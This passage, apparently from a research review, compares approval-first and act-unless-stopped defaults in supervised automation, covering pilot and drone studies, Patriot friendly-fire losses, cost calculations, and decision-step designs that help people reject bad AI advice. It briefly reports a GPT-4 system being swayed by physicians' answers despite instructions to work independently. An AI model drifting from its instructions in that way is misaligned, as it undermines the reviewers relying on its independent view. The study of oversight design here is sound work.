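| 8 | Acts, and informs the supervisor only if asked | Action |
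| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the supervisor | Action |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the supervisor | Action |

The default changes between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the system waits for the supervisor's approval. Level 6 is the clearest form of acting unless stopped, because she has a set time to object before the system acts. From level 7 upwards, she learns of an action only afterwards, if at all, so at best she can interrupt or undo it.

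The even numbering makes the step from level 5 to level 6 look no bigger than the others. At level 5, the machine carries out its own suggestion, which the operator had to do at level 4, but it still needs her approval first. The screen may hardly change at level 6, but if she leaves her desk for five minutes, the machine will act without the approval it would have needed at level 5. One system can also work at several levels. The chemical plant's program, for example, might adjust the feed at level 7 but need approval to open a relief valve.

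### What pilots prefer and what they miss

In *Automation management strategies*, Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots and found that they strongly preferred systems that wait for approval, most often because this kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards letting the system act unless stopped when time was short, workload was high, or the task mattered little. This makes sense for unimportant tasks, but a pilot who is too busy to approve actions may also miss one that he should stop.

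Most of these pilots had reason to be wary, since 78.2% said automation had surprised them at some point. Many also said overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both.

Asking pilots for approval helps only if they can see what is wrong with the request. Olson and Sarter had 30 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). In each descent, either the clearance set incompatible goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation before it acted.

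Pilots did worst at catching faults in how the automation carried out the clearance, and they were most likely to miss these faults when the automation did more than they expected. A pilot may check that the aircraft will descend as instructed but miss an unwanted change of speed because he didn't think to look for one. Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback from the automation and the difficulty of predicting its behaviour. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py" without seeing the script has similar trouble predicting what it will do.

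All the pilots in the simulator had to approve an action before the system took it, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done better with a veto. A pilot who doesn't notice a conflict will let the action go ahead under either arrangement. The results are a reason not to treat a person's approval as proof that they understood the action.

### Intervening too early or too late

In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed letting aircraft choose their own routes and keep their distance from one another. Air traffic controllers would step in only in exceptional cases. Dekker and Woods gave four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher the rules of this future system and asked them to solve a problem together, using a still picture of a radar screen.

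In the problem, an aircraft lost its radio where two streams of traffic crossed. It had just reported starting a climb, and its altitude reporting had also failed, so nobody knew how high it was or where it would go. One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft immediately. The others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might space the aircraft twice as far apart as necessary. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have swamped the controllers with messages. If they took control of only the nearest aircraft, they wouldn't know what those coming up behind would do. They considered sending a warning, but they couldn't say what the silent aircraft would do. They agreed on none of these plans, and one controller finally asked whether they had to do anything.

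Dekker and Woods describe a double bind for air traffic controllers deciding when to intervene. Controllers who intervene early don't yet know which aircraft are in danger, so they have to restrict many of them on thin evidence. If they wait until they know, they have little time left to give detailed instructions to a few aircraft as the situation gets worse. In both cases they need a stronger reason to override, because a needless early intervention disrupts many aircraft and a late one prevents less harm even when it is justified.

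An alarm doesn't remove the dilemma, because somebody has to set how sensitive it is. A sensitive alarm goes off before anyone can tell whether there is a real problem, while a less sensitive one leaves the controller to take over in the middle of one. Dekker and Woods would prefer a machine that shows when it is having more difficulty, and why, so the supervisor can investigate before choosing whether to take over.

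Experience may not teach controllers when to intervene either. After a close call, they may start intervening earlier. But intervening early removes the evidence of whether they needed to, so they may gradually go back to waiting, until another close call.

This was one discussion among six people, although Dekker and Woods found the same trade-offs when they used other incidents, such as thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure. They encouraged the group to consider as many possibilities as it could and set no hard time limit, which probably made agreement less likely, whereas real controllers would have had to choose something. They also did not test approval-first. If every aircraft had needed permission for every turn, controllers would have had the workload that the new system was supposed to remove.

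### One operator and four drones

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) came closer to a direct comparison. Each of its 12 participants supervised four simulated unmanned aircraft that had to destroy a list of targets on schedule. Three participants worked at each of four levels of automation, corresponding to Sheridan's levels 1, 2, 4 and 6. At the lower three levels, the participant had to order each aircraft to arm and fire. At level 6, the aircraft armed and fired automatically unless the participant vetoed it during a countdown of up to 30 seconds.

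Everyone flew a calm mission and a busy one. On the busy mission, people at level 6 scored significantly higher than people at level 4, but not significantly higher than those at levels 1 and 2. On the calm mission, scores did not differ significantly between levels. Aircraft at level 6 also spent the least time waiting for a person's attention.

The drawback of level 6 involved targets that commanders removed from the list during the mission. Participants received a message about each change, but if they didn't act on it, the aircraft could still destroy the target. There are too few data to support the claim in the report's summary that level 6 had more of these wrongful attacks. The 12 participants made eight such errors in total, seven of them on the busy mission, and the difference between levels was far from significant (*p* = 0.88). Level 1 was also among the worst, and a default of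 firing can't explain the errors there because an aircraft at that level fired only when a person ordered it to.

Mitchell and colleagues left out level 5 because they considered it similar to level 6, so they did not test a change in the default alone. Participants at the lower levels had to arm and fire, while those at level 6 only had to watch for mistakes, so the experiment changed the workload along with the default. Running level 5 with the same countdown, and cancelling the shot if time ran out without approval, would have separated the two effects.

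The low scores at level 4 aren't evidence against approval-first either. At that level, the computer suggested postponing certain targets to spread out the work, and participants spent so long trying to arrange postponements that they neglected their aircraft. Mitchell and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ruff and colleagues whose results favoured approval-first over both manual control and act-unless-stopped for supervising several drones.

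A veto also takes more attention than it might seem. Participants at level 6 answered messages no faster than those who did everything by hand, which suggests they had little attention to spare. Mitchell and colleagues think these participants were working hard to keep track of actions they no longer ordered themselves.

### Patriot

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system can work either way. In semi-automatic mode, it launches a missile only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it launches unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how the automatic mode contributed to the friendly-fire deaths of 2003. Hawley, an army research psychologist, had worked with the system for more than 35 years and was giving his own views, not the army's.

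Early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. Commanders then wanted a second look before any further launch, so they had units put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Launchers on standby could not fire, so the default was temporarily not to launch.

Radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. A battalion-level officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit an American F/A-18. According to Hawley, the officer either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. He expected to decide separately whether to fire, but his order had already changed the default from not firing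 to firing.

The loss of the Tornado is harder to blame on the default. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Tornado did not respond to an electronic identity check, probably because its transponder had lost power. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched. If they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

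That sounds like a decision to fire based on the machine's classification, rather than a failure to veto. If the Ministry of Defence describes the launch correctly, a rule requiring approval would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew would have approved. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that American investigators likewise concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. Hawley, by contrast, connects both losses with the army's reliance on automatic mode.

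The crew's training made approval likely. Moving a decision back to a person does little good if the person hasn't learned when to doubt the machine. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes a culture of "trusting the system without question" and blames the operators less than the people who designed the system and its training. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still considered training inadequate for complex engagements after a test it reported on in 2013.

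Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, so Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on only about one sortie in 20,000. These rare mistakes made up a large share of Patriot's engagements because it engaged only nine enemy missiles. The board concluded that the largely automatic procedure that a heavy missile attack would require was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

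### Comparing the two arrangements

Whether approval-first is worth its extra work depends on how many more harmful actions it prevents and how much harm each would do. Suppose a system proposes *N* actions, of which *M* are harmful. Let *d* be the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, *f* the share of good actions that she blocks by mistake, and *t* the time she spends on each action. If a harmful action that gets through costs *A* and a blocked good action costs *B*, the total cost is

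*M*(1 − *d*)*A* + (*N* − *M*)*fB* + *Nt*.

The table shows this calculation for 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, with all inputs invented for illustration. The 20% detection rate under approval-first is slightly higher than the 14% that Anthropic measured for single dangerous commands. The rate under act-unless-stopped is lower because some actions would finish before anyone could stop them.

| | Approval-first | Act-unless-stopped |
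|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught (assumed) | 20% | 10% |
| Good actions blocked by mistake (assumed) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Review time per action (assumed) | 5 seconds | 1 second |
| Harmful actions let through | 8 | 9 |
| Good actions blocked | 100 | 10 |
| Total review time | 13.9 hours | 2.8 hours |

If each good action she blocked takes six minutes to put right, reviewing actions and fixing the wrongly blocked ones takes 23.9 hours under approval-first and 3.8 hours under act-unless-stopped. Approval-first therefore takes about 20 more hours of work to prevent one more harmful action, so it is the better choice only if a harmful action does more than 20 hours' worth of damage on average.

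This break-even point depends heavily on the detection rates. If the reviewer caught 60% of harmful actions under approval-first, as people did in Yan's experiment with plainly worded prompts, the same 20 hours would prevent five more harmful actions, and the break-even point would fall to about four hours per harmful action. If fatigue reduced her detection rate to 10%, she would let through nine harmful actions under either arrangement. Approval-first would then be worse however much harm those actions did, because the extra work would not prevent any more of them.

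Suppose instead that harmful actions happen too fast for anyone to stop, as when an agent deletes a folder in a fraction of a second. Under act-unless-stopped, nobody would bother to watch, all ten harmful actions would get through, and the break-even point would be about 12 hours. In this case, act-unless-stopped is effectively no supervision, so the comparison is between approval-first and no supervision.

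These figures assume that the reviewer looks at every action. If she is away for a random quarter of them and unanswered requests lapse, approval-first lets through six harmful actions on average, and act-unless-stopped about nine. But approval-first also blocks about 2,570 good actions. Counting six minutes for each, the break-even point rises to about 81 hours. It would be much lower if the requests could wait for her return with little harm.

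The system could instead wait for approval only on doubtful actions. Suppose a filter picks out 200 actions, including nine of the ten harmful ones, and the rest go ahead without review. The reviewer spends 30 seconds on each of the 200, refusing 60% of the harmful ones and 5% of the others. She would then let through between four and five harmful actions in total, block about ten good ones, and finish in 1.7 hours. Act-unless-stopped would let through more harmful actions, take longer, and block at least as many good ones. Even if the filter flagged only four of the ten harmful actions, this arrangement would let through slightly fewer of them than approval-first.

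That result depends on people reviewing each request more carefully when there are 200 than when there are 10,000, which is plausible but not certain. The calculation also adds up average losses in hours, which is reasonable for spoiled files and lost production but a poor way to decide about a launch that could kill a friendly crew.

### Refusing unless there is permission

Computer security has a well-known argument for making "no" the default. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends *fail-safe defaults*, meaning that a system should deny access unless someone has explicitly granted it, rather than allow everything that isn't on a list of prohibitions.

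Their reason was that people leave things off either kind of list, but notice sooner when the list is of permitted actions. Suppose the plant's program may open only the valves that an engineer has listed. If he forgets one, the program can't do its job and somebody soon complains. If the program may open any valve except those he has prohibited, a forgotten valve causes no trouble until the program opens it at the wrong moment.

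This is a good reason to start a new AI agent with few permissions, but it doesn't show that asking about every action is safe. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle protects a system from actions that nobody has permitted, but not from those a tired person permits by clicking "approve". A very strict list of permissions will also produce more requests to click through.

### Approvals that expire

An approval can also outlast the conditions that justified it. Suppose the operator agrees at 10 p.m. to let the program raise the feed, but the program doesn't do so until 3 a.m., after the thermometers have begun to give conflicting readings. If the approval had expired at 11 p.m., the default would have gone back to no action and the program would have needed new approval.

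A short expiry time reduces this risk but leads to more requests. Suppose conditions change at random about once every 20 hours. The chance that they have changed since the approval is about 5% after one hour and 33% after eight. But an operator who renews her approval every hour answers eight times as many requests as she would renewing it every eight, and may read them less carefully.

Tying the approval to the conditions would be better where the system can measure them. The operator could approve a higher feed as long as the two thermometers stay within two degrees of each other. She would then get a new request when she had something new to consider. This works only for changes that somebody anticipated, so a time limit is still useful as a backstop.

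Patriot's automatic mode can be seen as an approval with no such limits. Someone had agreed in advance to fire at whatever the system classified as a ballistic missile, and that approval still applied when the officer brought the launchers to ready. If the switch to standby had also cancelled automatic mode, his order would have prepared the launchers without firing a missile.

### When stopping is dangerous

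Saltzer and Schroeder could treat refusal as the safe outcome because a person who can't open a file can usually ask for access and try again. Some processes don't leave time for this. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air while its crew think, and an overheating chemical reactor gets hotter while a request for emergency cooling waits for approval.

The override threshold applies here too, but the program has to use it without a person. If skipping a needed burst of cooling does far more harm than running a needless one, the program should start cooling by itself even when the reactor probably doesn't need it.

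Air defence against ballistic missiles is an extreme case. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force required Patriot crews to get its specific authorisation for every launch, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that. Patriot did not need to shoot at any more missiles in that war, so we can't tell from it how much harm the rule would have done. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) argue in *The Human Side of Automation* that air defence will need more automation as threats get faster, despite the friendly-fire losses.

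A designer could let the default depend on conditions, so that the system waits for approval when friendly aircraft are nearby and acts without it during a heavy missile attack. This would fit the harm each kind of mistake would do better than one fixed rule. But whenever a default can change, people may be wrong about which one is in force, as the officer was. The display would therefore have to show what will happen if nobody acts, as well as the name of the mode.

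Stopping halfway can also be worse than either finishing or never starting. If a person interrupts an AI agent that is moving customer records to a new database, some records may be in the old database, some in the new one and some in both. A stop button for such a task should either let the agent finish the current batch or return the records to where they were. Otherwise, a person who knows that stopping will leave the records scattered has a good reason not to press it.

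### Designers who overlook the default

Many designers may never consider which default to choose. Stanford GSB's *The Power of Doing Nothing* (2018) describes experiments in which one person tried to get another to pick a particular option and could choose the default. The obvious strategy was to make the desired option the default, but people did so only about half the time, no better than chance. Results were similar for business executives, medical students and people without professional training. In a survey of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, 90.1% of members had expected people to use the obvious strategy.

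The researchers call this *default neglect*. Participants had some idea of why defaults work. When asked about laziness, they correctly predicted that lazy people would be more likely to keep a default. But when asked only about defaults, they failed to predict that people would keep them.

These participants were trying to influence another person's choice. An engineer who sets a default for supervised automation has a different aim, and may know much more about how operators behave. Still, Patriot's history suggests that engineers can adopt a default without fully considering its effects. Hawley says that Patriot had an automatic mode because one was available from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and because it might have been useful in some Cold War situations. Unlike Patriot, Safeguard did not have to pick out enemies among many friendly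 aircraft. When Patriot first entered service, the army's guidance was not to use the automatic mode, but after the 1991 Gulf War the army came to rely on it.

A simple precaution would be to have designers write down, for every action the system can take, what happens if nobody responds and who would be harmed if that default were wrong. Stanford GSB reports that people reason better about defaults when asked about a specific cause, such as laziness, so a specific question might help designers too. The experiments don't show whether it would lead them to choose better defaults.

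## Which changes to the decision step help people reject a bad default?

Asking people to write a short reason for each decision has the best support so far. In a classroom experiment, it cut students' acceptance of flawed AI suggestions from 65% to 41% without making them reject more of the sound ones. People also resist bad advice better when they record their own answer before seeing the machine's, though they may benefit less from good advice. The favourable results come almost entirely from students and online workers.

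A change that led people to reject everything would catch every bad recommendation, so the number of good recommendations lost matters as much as the number of bad ones caught. Suppose a share *q* of recommendations is bad. A change makes people reject an extra share *b* of the bad ones and an extra share *g* of the good ones, and adds time *t* to each decision. If *L* is again the cost of leaving a wrong recommendation in place and *F* the cost of overriding a right one, the change is worthwhile when

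*qbL* > (1 − *q*)*gF* + *t*.

### Writing down a reason

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, ran the classroom experiment in a data science course at an American university. Students had up to 20 minutes to write a data analysis proposal, and the language model GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions to each one. Four were sound. The other four were deliberately flawed, with an invented or misapplied theory and fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

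Acceptance fell for all four kinds of flaw. Students who gave reasons accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% in the other group. Chance could explain this difference, and the true effect could also be a drop of a few points.

Many of the students' reasons were shallow. Those who accepted flawed suggestions often wrote only something like "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary". Only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be false, while 18 objected only that it was irrelevant to their hypothesis or contradicted it. Students who reject a fabricated reference only because it doesn't fit their hypothesis may well accept the next one that supports it.

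It is also unclear whether the reasons themselves helped. Among students who didn't simply accept everything, those who had to give reasons took a median of 297 seconds over the eight suggestions, compared with 121 seconds for the others. The students who gave reasons may have done better just because they spent longer. The request may also have hinted that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues doubt this because acceptance of sound suggestions didn't fall. But a hint could have made students read more closely without making them suspicious of everything. Tao and colleagues propose adding a group that writes equally long text without evaluating the suggestion.

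Writing reasons took about 22 extra seconds per suggestion. At the chemical plant, a wrong recommendation left in place loses nineteen hours. If the effect carried over there, writing reasons would save about 14 minutes per recommendation when 5% of recommendations are wrong, but only about 16 seconds when 0.1% are wrong, which is less than the time spent writing. The effect might also be smaller at the plant, because half the suggestions in the classroom were flawed, and people who rarely meet an error may look less hard for one.

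These students had to justify acceptances as well as rejections. Judges in Kentucky had to give a reason only for departing from the recommendation, so agreeing with it was easier. Adding a "reason for override" box to a plant's shift form, without a similar box for accepting, would create the same problem.

### Making people choose

Another approach is to remove the preselected answer, so that nothing goes through until the person chooses. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, 2009) studied a company that required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan. Initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than under a rule that left people out unless they signed up. In their theoretical model, requiring a choice works best when people procrastinate and want different things, while a default works better for people who know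 little about finance.

For the plant operator, this would mean a form with neither "hold feed" nor "cut feed" selected in advance. She would still see the recommendation, which may influence her even without a default. The students who gave no reasons also had to make a choice on every suggestion, and they still accepted 65% of the flawed ones. To measure the effect of preselecting an answer, researchers could show all operators the same recommendations, preselect the recommended option for half of them, and count how many right and wrong recommendations each group accepts.

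Forced choice also doesn't remove the need for a default in a running process. A designer can require a reactor operator to make a decision every hour, but still has to choose what the reactor does until the operator decides.

Tao and colleagues found no clear evidence that deciding on each item separately keeps people from accepting everything, though they had expected it would. In a third group of 62 students, who first chose between accepting all the suggestions, rejecting all of them, or accepting some, 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% of those who had to decide one by one without giving reasons. The groups were small enough that the true difference could be about 15 points in either direction. A configuration error also stopped students who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether deciding one by one helps people who are already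 selective. Very small pieces may even be harder to judge, which could be part of why Claude Code users reject far more plans than single commands.

### Making rejection as quick as acceptance

Commercial writing assistants typically let users accept every suggestion with one click, while accepting only some takes a click and a judgement for each. For students who decided one by one, rejecting a suggestion took the same effort as accepting it, yet nearly a third still accepted everything. This suggests that the extra clicks weren't the main obstacle to rejecting suggestions, although the two arrangements also differed in other ways.

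In the plant example, an extra burden equal to one hour of production raised the override threshold from 5% to 10%. Removing the burden should therefore change the operator's decision only when she puts the chance of a hot spot between 5% and 10%. If she puts it at 1% because she never compared the thermometers, removing the burden won't help.

A test could give two groups of operators the same recommendations. One group could reject them with a keypress, and the other would have to fill in a form. If the researchers planted faults ranging from faint to obvious, easier rejection should help most with the doubtful ones in between. The researchers should also measure the work that follows a rejection. An operator who rejects "hold feed" still has to decide how far to cut the feed, so a ready-made alternative beside the recommendation might save her more effort than a quicker button.

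### Judging before seeing the advice

People who have already reached an answer can compare it with the machine's, but they may also cling to it when the machine is right. Dong Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested both possibilities with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Each read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a rationale for it. One group of 80 answered before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise. Another 80 saw the recommendation first. For each participant, six recommendations matched an expert panel's answers, and six contained a plausible teaching error.

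| | Own judgement first | Recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

On these averages, judging first gains 16 points when the advice is misleading and loses one point when it is good. If all errors matter equally, judging first is worthwhile once about 6% of recommendations are misleading. But the loss is uncertain, and the data are also compatible with a true loss of around ten points. Judging first would then be worthwhile only if nearly 40% of recommendations were misleading, and a system that bad would probably not stay in use for long.

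In the experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, laypeople who judged simulated criminal cases were less accurate when they saw wrong advice before giving their own judgement. Some public systems show the machine's answer first, including RisCanvi, the Catalan tool for predicting reoffending that the paper simulates. Officials disagree with RisCanvi's assessments 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. This doesn't prove that the officials are careless, because most assessments may be low-risk and correct, and an 18% risk may be worth acting on if other prisoners' risk is much lower.

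A trial with practising physicians gives more reason to worry that judging first can reduce accuracy. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to consult a version of GPT-4 either before or after forming their own view of written cases. Those who saw the AI's view first scored 85% on average, compared with 82% for those who judged first, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone scored close to 90%, while physicians without it scored 75%, so the answer that physicians formed first, and might then stick to, was usually weaker than the AI's.

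The AI may have caused part of the loss. Physicians who made their own judgment first then pasted it into the system, and Everett and colleagues saw signs that the AI's analysis was influenced by those answers, even though it had been instructed to work independently. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same influence in its title. A designer can avoid this by having the AI record its answer before it receives the person's, and then showing the two together.

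### Waiting for the advice, or asking for it

A delay may encourage people to form a view while they wait, and so may giving advice only on request, because the person starts on the problem alone. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested both as *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt a quick judgement to make people think. In their study, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75% of the time.

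Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click a button to see the suggestion, or answer first and then have a chance to revise. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in these last three conditions followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw it immediately. They found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8%, but people without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

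Overall accuracy in finding the ingredient hardly changed, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and people did much better on those with forcing, so they must have done worse on the rest, where the averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. At this error rate, the gain from rejecting more bad advice and the loss from rejecting more good advice roughly cancelled out.

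Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites a study in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 online participants review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving their final feedback, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a key step changed, some about both, and some about neither.

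People who considered the assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who considered a changed step missed the most, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. Answering both sets of questions didn't detectably help either. A further analysis, adjusted for differences between participants, gave the assumptions group the lowest accuracy instead of the highest. It also reversed the ranking of the tasks, which suggests that the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. If so, the adjusted analysis would support asking questions about assumptions. Until Ghosh and colleagues explain the conflict, their experiment is weak support for either view.

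Advice on request would also be a poor way to deliver an alarm, because an operator who doesn't suspect a hot spot won't ask about one. The students in Skitka's simulated cockpit did better overall with an aid because it announced events they would otherwise have mishandled.

### Why explanations and confidence scores can fail

An explanation helps someone reject a bad recommendation if it makes the mistake easier to find. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the recommendation took less effort than solving the problem unaided. At the plant, an explanation that the average temperature is normal would be true but wouldn't help, because the program's mistake is to rely on the average. Showing the two readings side by side would let the operator find the problem quickly.

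People may not read the explanation at all. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. In addition to the explanation, some participants in their experiment saw the AI's confidence level whenever it was low. They did no better than participants who saw only the explanation.

Even experts can misuse confidence scores. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions, given as probabilities, did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information when the two overlapped.

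Counting the same evidence twice can make a person far too confident. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 90% chance that holding the feed is right, and the program also displays 90%. If they used separate evidence and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the combined probability would be about 99%. If both relied on the same thermometer reading, it would still be 90%, and the 10% chance of a mistake would be above the 5% override threshold. But if she treated the shared reading as separate evidence, she would put the chance of a mistake at about 1% and leave the feed alone.

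A confidence score is also useful only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians using a decision aid diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the aid was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Their own confidence did not track the aid's accuracy. The researchers plan to display the aid's certainty beside its suggestions, which should help when the aid is uncertain but not when it is wrong and still confident. For example, a program that averages two thermometers would be just as confident on a night with a hot spot as on any other night.

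### The costs of slowing people down

Users' opinions are a poor guide to which designs work, so a manager who chose a design by satisfaction survey could easily pick the wrong one. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and that people who liked and trusted their system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Ghosh and colleagues' participants rated the two sets of questions together as the most helpful, although the combination had no detectable effect on how many errors they missed.

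Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't. The difference was clear when participants had to choose both the ingredient to remove and the best replacement, but both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient alone when the AI was wrong. Tao and colleagues worry that written reasons may mostly help students who already know enough to recognise a fabricated theory.

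People can also get used to the friction. None of these experiments followed people using a forcing design for more than one session, and some of the students were repeating reasons within a single class. Someone who approves 200 of an AI agent's actions a day would spend about 73 more minutes on them if each took an extra 22 seconds. They might understandably start pasting the same sentence into every box, and the reasons would then be no more useful than a click on "approve". It would probably be better to ask for a reason only on the few actions that are doubtful or hard to undo. A trial lasting several weeks could compare this with asking every time, using planted errors to see which group still notices them at the end.

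Bad advice can mislead even trained professionals, so a better decision step could help them too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Because everyone worked alone first, the experiment doesn't test whether judging first helps. Showing experts their earlier answers may still help, since few people will remember an estimate from two weeks before.

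Under time pressure, the experts did not make these errors more often, but they made larger ones and relied on the AI more. A forcing step that uses up scarce time could therefore increase the reliance it is meant to reduce. Twenty-two seconds is a small part of the ten minutes the plant operator may have before a hot spot damages the reactor. A crew on an unstable approach can't spare that much time and would have to decide beforehand what calls for a go-around.

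## Which rules and working arrangements make it easier to stop a system or call for help?

People get help more often when it comes automatically than when somebody has to ask for it. In a trial at 11 American hospitals, ordering a specialist consultation by default, which doctors could cancel, raised the share of patients who got one from 17% to 44%, though it didn't shorten their hospital stays. Where people still have to speak up, formal authority to stop a system or call for help seems to achieve little unless somebody responds quickly and tolerates false alarms. The evidence for this comes mostly from comparing workplaces, not from experiments.

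### Toyota's stop cord

A Toyota assembly line usually keeps moving after a worker pulls the cord, although Toyota UK's *Andon* describes every worker on the line as free to stop production that way. In Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), the consultant Mark Graban follows a handbook by Liker and Meier to explain what happens after a pull.

Suppose a worker can't get a seatbelt to screw in properly. She pulls a cord that sounds an alarm and lights a lamp showing which station needs help. A team leader hurries over while the line keeps moving to the *fixed position*, the end of the current work cycle, which may be 5 to 30 seconds away. If they solve the problem before then, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops; otherwise, it stops at the fixed position. Only one segment stops at first, because there are a few minutes' worth of cars between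 segments, so the next one can keep working.

According to a 1992 Toyota booklet, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), the delay before the line stops gives the supervisor time to solve the problem and keeps the workstations synchronized if the line does stop. The delay also lets workers finish the job they are doing, because breaking off halfway could cause new mistakes.

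The first pull also changes the default from running to stopping, so the line will stop unless somebody clears the problem. The worker doesn't have to persuade anyone to stop the line, and a leader can't keep it running by ignoring her.

The delay also means that a false alarm wastes much less labour. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping and restarting a segment wastes 100 minutes of labour, and that catching a defect at once saves 400. If every pull stopped the line immediately, a worker should pull only when the chance of a defect is above 100/(100 + 400), or 20%. If instead the leader spends one minute on each false alarm and clears 95% of them before the line stops, a false alarm wastes six minutes on average. The threshold falls to 6/406, about 1.5%, so it makes sense to pull the cord even for something that only looks odd.

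These figures don't include the consequences for the worker who pulls the cord. According to Lean Blog, a lamp with her station's number lights up at once, while a defect she misses may never be traced back to her. Whether she pulls the cord again probably depends on how the leader reacts when she is wrong.

Somebody must also be free to respond when a worker pulls the cord. Liker and Meier advise against installing a cord until the work is stable and there are enough team leaders to respond. Graban has seen a hospital send its "stop the line" calls to an email inbox or a phone that sometimes went to voicemail.

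At the chemical plant, a similar button could summon the shift engineer and start a five-minute countdown. If he didn't clear the alarm in that time, the program would cut the feed. This would work only if cutting the feed were safe for the reactor. The engineer might also clear a genuine alarm, as Enbridge's staff did when they explained away their leak alarms.

### Authority that nobody uses

Many industrial companies give every worker *stop-work authority*, the right to halt a job that looks dangerous. The simplest form has no step where a team leader comes to check the problem before work stops. The worker must either stop the job or let it continue, so a false alarm costs more and is more embarrassing than it would be with that step.

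The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation of a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, shows that the right to stop work can achieve little on its own. Workers gathered around a leaking pipe while the unit was still running. Some thought the unit should be shut down, and company policy gave them the authority to insist, but nobody used it. The pipe ruptured and a cloud of vapour engulfed 19 people, who all escaped alive. One accident can't show how often workers use this authority, and investigators may never report the cases where using it prevented an accident.

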